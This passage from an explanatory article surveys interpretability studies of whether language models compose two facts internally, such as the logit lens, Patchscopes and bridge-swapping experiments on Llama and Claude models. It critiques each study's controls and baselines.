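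Editing the first fact is therefore the better test of composition, provided the experimenter also shows that the edit can change other answers. One way to show this is to include chains whose subject and answer never appear together in the training text. If the old answer persists just as often for these chains, the edit probably failed. If it persists mainly for pairs that often appear together, the model more likely stores a direct link between subject and answer. The experimenter would also need to match the chains for how often their individual facts appear, since a model may store more copies of a well-known fact and an edit may miss some of them.

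## Evidence from inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal states can look there for the bridge, such as 1984 in the Johansson question. The weakest evidence is that the bridge can be read from those states. The evidence is stronger if the model answers correctly more often when the bridge is readable. It is strongest if researchers replace the bridge and the answer changes to match the replacement.

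### Reading the bridge

A language model's last step converts its final internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same conversion to a state from an earlier layer to see which words already score highest. Activation patching means copying a state from one run of a model into another and observing the effect. Patchscopes uses this to interpret a state by copying it into a second prompt, where it replaces an "x" at the end of a list of names with descriptions. If the model continues with "John Lennon", the state probably encoded John Lennon.

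In February 2024, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues published *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, an early large study with the logit lens. They built a dataset called TwoHopFact, with 45,595 two-hop questions of 52 types, then tested three sizes of Llama 2 and measured each hop separately. Several of them also worked on SOCRATES, which came out nine months later.

For the first hop, they measured how strongly the model recalls the bridge at the end of the phrase that describes it:

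recall score = log p(first token of the bridge's name),

where p is the probability from the logit lens. In "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the bridge is Stevie Wonder. His score should be higher after "the singer of 'Superstition'" than after "the singer of 'Thriller'" or "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". The comparison with "a plagiarist" keeps the song, so a mere association between the song and Stevie Wonder can't explain a difference.

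For the second hop, they tested whether the model uses the bridge. They calculated whether a tiny push towards a higher recall score would make the model's predictions more like those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Their measure of similarity was

consistency score = −½ × [H(p₂, p₁) + H(p₁, p₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the predicted probabilities after the one-hop and two-hop prompts, and H is cross-entropy, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts the other. The table shows how often each score rose, at the layer with the best result. Chance is 50%.

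| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, compared with another song | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, compared with another relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

Yang and colleagues called the evidence substantial for the first hop and moderate for the second. Only the first hop improved with model size.

Even the first-hop result is weaker than it looks, because the 71% for the smallest model came from its last layer. A high score there means the model might write Stevie Wonder's name next, but it has no layers left in which to use his identity to find his mother.

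The evidence that the hops work together is weaker still. For the smallest model, both effects occurred in 46% of questions when the comparison was with another song. The researchers used 25% as the chance level, but two unrelated effects with these success rates could coincide in up to 0.71 × 0.64 = 45% of questions. The result is therefore little evidence that one hop leads to the other.

The study also didn't control for shortcuts. It describes no search for subjects and answers that appear together in training text, and no test of whether the model could guess the answer from part of the question. Names in the question could also reveal the bridge. One of the question types with the strongest results asks for the president of the country with a given national anthem, and the title of one anthem, "Azat u ankakh Artsakh", includes the name Artsakh. These shortcuts don't directly inflate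 the study's figures, because it measured changes in internal states instead of correct answers. But because of them, the path it detected may not have produced the model's answer, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Whether a readable bridge predicts success

Biran and colleagues compared questions that a model answered correctly with questions it got wrong even though it could give both facts correctly on their own. They had removed questions that the model could answer with part of their text missing, but they didn't search training text for stored answers. They used Patchscopes to look for the bridge at the last token of the subject, such as "Imagine" in the question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine".

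| Model | Bridge readable, right answers | Bridge readable, wrong answers | First readable layer, right answers | First readable layer, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56% | 41% | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 49% | 48% | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 46% | 46% | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 63% | 57% | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% | 78% | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Pythia 12B | 73% | 61% | 5.0 | 6.3 |

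A readable bridge was a poor predictor of success, as it was clearly more common with right answers in only two of the six models. A readable answer didn't guarantee success either. Patchscopes could find the right answer at the end of the prompt in 33–65% of the cases the models got wrong, compared with 71–86% of those they got right.

In the SOCRATES paper, Yang and colleagues applied Patchscopes to Mistral 7B, a small open model, and found the bridge more often when it was a country than when it was a year. The best models also answer country questions much more accurately than year questions. Together, these results suggest that models often fail year questions because they don't form a clear representation of the year.

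But the method may favor countries. Patchscopes prompts the model to name something and describe it, which suits a country like Israel better than a year like 1984. A model that guesses a common name is also more likely to get the country right than the year. To guard against one such bias, the researchers removed Syria, the only country among the examples, from the standard Patchscopes prompt. A further check would be to insert states from prompts that name the country or year outright. If Patchscopes still recovered years less often, the tool would account for part of the difference.

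### Correct answers without a readable bridge

Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens on questions that Llama 3 3B answered correctly and whose separate facts it could also recall. They scored the bridge by its reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the bridge is the model's top token, ½ if it is second, and so on.

The results varied widely between tasks. When the model had to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite usually appeared in the middle layers. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director almost never appeared. Most individual questions also gave a clear result, with the highest score for a bridge either below 0.1 or at least 0.5 in 82% of questions.

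The model was only slightly more accurate on tasks with readable bridges (r² = 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect relationship). Across all tasks, bridges were more readable when the model answered correctly, but the researchers attribute this mainly to the mix of tasks. Within individual tasks, bridges were often readable even when the model answered incorrectly.

A better predictor of whether the bridge was readable was how simply the model could get from the question to the answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick represented each input and answer as a vector, the list of numbers a model uses for a word. For some tasks, adding the same vector to any input's vector gave a result close to the right answer's vector. The better this worked for a task, the less often the bridge was readable (r² = 0.65). They concluded that the model sometimes goes directly from input to answer.

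This is suggestive, but the model may still represent a bridge that the logit lens can't read. The lens can find a director only if the state already favors the first token of the director's name. The researchers saw broadly similar patterns when they repeated the analysis with a version of Patchscopes, but the relationship with the vectors was weaker (r² = 0.30). Their prompts, which gave examples without describing the task, may also have encouraged direct answers. They left out words such as "director" to avoid pushing the model towards composition. An ordinary two-hop question describes the bridge, so it might lead the model to represent the bridge more often.

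### Bridges that form too late

Biran and colleagues used back-patching to test whether models find the bridge too late to look up the second fact. They copied a state from a later layer to the same position in an earlier layer, then let the model continue. This gave the model another pass through some of its layers, much as in a looped model.

Biran and colleagues tried this on the questions that the models had got wrong. Depending on the model, moving the state at the end of the subject corrected 32–66% of the answers, and moving the state at the end of the prompt corrected 36–62%. They took these results as support for their explanation that models often resolve the first hop too late.

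These rates overstate how often lateness was the problem, because a question counted as fixed if any pair of layers worked. A model with 32 layers has 32 × 31 ÷ 2 = 496 pairs. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by luck, at least one would succeed 1 − 0.999⁴⁹⁶ = 39% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, so 39% isn't an estimate of the true rate of lucky successes, but the experiment needs a baseline to rule them out. The researchers could have chosen one pair of layers on some questions and tested it on others, or tried the same number of patches with unrelated states.

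The readings in the table above give only mixed support for the idea that the bridge appears later for wrong answers than for correct ones. It did so in four of the six models, but the delay ranged from 0.2 layers in Llama 2 7B to three layers in Llama 3 8B. In the other two, the bridge appeared slightly earlier for wrong answers.

### Answers that appear before the bridge

If a model composes facts one at a time, the bridge should form before the answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions with two to four hops from MQuAKE, the dataset for testing edited facts. The researchers used Patchscopes to look for the first bridge at the end of the subject and for the answer at the end of the question. The table covers questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly and for which both entities were readable.

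| Number of hops | Questions | Answer appeared in an earlier layer than the first bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 258 | 37% |
| Three | 185 | 46% |
| Four | 116 | 70% |

On average, the answer to a four-hop question appeared at layer 4.2 and the first bridge at layer 5.6. GPT-J, the other model tested, showed the expected order on average, with the first bridge at layer 5.4 and the answer at layer 9.5.

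One possible reason is that the model starts with a guess. The state at the end of a question can reflect the question's wording even in a low layer, and a question about an official language makes "English" a good guess before the model has identified any country. Liu and colleagues warn that Patchscopes is noisy in low layers and often names common entities by chance. When they reran the analysis without the 90% of outputs that least resembled the question, the answer to four-hop questions still came first in Llama 3, though by less than one layer on average. But this filter wouldn't remove a plausible guess. A better test would be to delete the subject and see whether the answer still appears early.

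The researchers propose that a model follows several paths to an answer at once:

P(answer) = Σ P(path) × P(answer given path).

One path goes through the bridges, the intermediate answers that connect the facts, and another recalls the answer directly from the wording of the question. Direct recall can influence the final choice, much as an intuition would. An answer that appears in the early layers is compatible with composition, because the model may recall a candidate there and still work through the bridges in later layers.

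To test whether the early states matter, they ran each question again with random noise added to the subject. They then copied single states from the noisy run into the normal one and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, damaging low-layer states near the end of the question did more harm than damaging those at the subject. In Llama 3, it did much less harm. The experiment shows where the models held useful information, but not whether that information was an early answer, because noise destroys everything in a state.

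### Replacing the bridge

A swap is more informative than noise because researchers can predict the particular new answer it should produce. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku through its features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts. They traced how features affect one another using the method from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues), which replaces parts of a model with an approximation that is easier to interpret. A path in the approximation might not exist in the original model, so they checked their results by intervening on the original.

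Researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the model identified Texas internally and combined it with a feature for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A stored link from Dallas to Austin can't explain this, because it wouldn't produce "Sacramento".

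Composition and recall both contributed to the model's answer. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* presented the swap as a sign that the model was reasoning instead of repeating memorized associations, but the researchers also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin, according to a summary on the blog *claude thoughts*.

Suppose each capital starts with a score of 1, and the model names the one with the highest score. The path through the state adds 3 to that state's capital, and the direct path from Dallas adds 2 to Austin.

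| Intervention | Austin | Sacramento | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1 | Austin |
| Block the path through Texas | 3 | 1 | Austin |
| Block the direct path | 4 | 1 | Austin |
| Replace Texas with California | 3 | 4 | Sacramento |

Blocking either path leaves the answer unchanged, so an experimenter who blocked only one could wrongly conclude that that path did nothing. The swap changes the answer, even though the direct path supplied two of the five points the paths added to Austin. If the direct path had added four points instead of two, the model would have kept answering "Austin" after the swap, even though it was also composing. A test that checks only whether the answer changes would not reveal this mixture, so the experimenter should measure how much the score or probability of each answer changes.

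### Controls for a swap

Besides the bridge, a state taken from another question may already contain that question's answer, or information about which relation to apply. To help separate these possibilities, Khandelwal and Pavlick swapped in a state from a prompt with the same first step but a different second step, and tracked four possible answers.

For example, the model might be processing a prompt for the Spanish for the opposite of "bogus" when the researchers insert a state from a prompt for the German for the opposite of "philosophical". The bridges are "authentic" and "practical". The table shows the average changes over many word pairs, apparently measured in reciprocal rank.

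| Answer tracked | What a rise would suggest | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| auténtico | The original answer became stronger | −0.95 |
| authentisch | The state carried the instruction to use German | −0.40 |
| práctico | The state carried the new bridge | +0.20 |
| praktisch | The state carried the other prompt's answer, or both the new bridge and the instruction | +0.24 |

The rise for "práctico" is good evidence that the model uses the bridge, because neither original prompt has this answer. But the patch lowered the old answer, "auténtico", much more than it raised "práctico", the expected new one. The patch had smaller effects on tasks about products and the companies that make them, though within those tasks it had more effect on questions with a readable bridge than on those without one. In a pair of arithmetic tasks, the patch mainly transferred the other prompt's answer, which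 is no evidence that the model used a bridge.

A swap therefore needs several controls. In the Johansson question, an experimenter could replace the state at the end of "In the year Scarlett Johansson was born" with one of the following:

| Replacement | Expected result if the model uses the year |
|---|---|
| The year Prince Harry was born (also 1984) | The answer stays the United States |
| The year Rihanna was born (1988) | The answer becomes South Korea |
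| An unrelated description, such as "the author of Hamlet" | The United States may become less likely, but South Korea gains little |
| Random noise that changes the state by the same amount | The United States may become less likely, but South Korea gains little |

Patching in the state from a prompt about Prince Harry, who was also born in 1984, tests whether the same bridge works when it comes from another context. If the answer changes, either the patch disrupts the model or the replaced state contained something else about Johansson that the model needs. Harry is a better choice than an American born in 1984 because an American's nationality could also suggest the United States.

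The unrelated description and the noise show how much any disturbance changes the answer. Suppose South Korea's probability rises to 40% with Rihanna's birth year and to 3% with the unrelated description. The effect of the new bridge is then

40% − 3% = 37 percentage points.

A fall in the probability of the United States wouldn't be enough, since noise can cause that too.

The experimenter should also name South Korea as the target before running the test, and choose the layer and position using a separate set of questions. Otherwise, trying many layers and reporting any that work would create the same problem as back-patching. Khandelwal and Pavlick fixed their target answers in advance and used one typical layer and position for all their patches, but they don't describe a control with noise or with the same bridge from another context.

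Word order also matters. When a question opens with "In the year Rihanna was born", the state after this phrase can't reflect the part about the Olympics, which comes later. If the question ends with this phrase instead, the state may already contain "South Korea", and the experimenter could transfer the answer along with the year.
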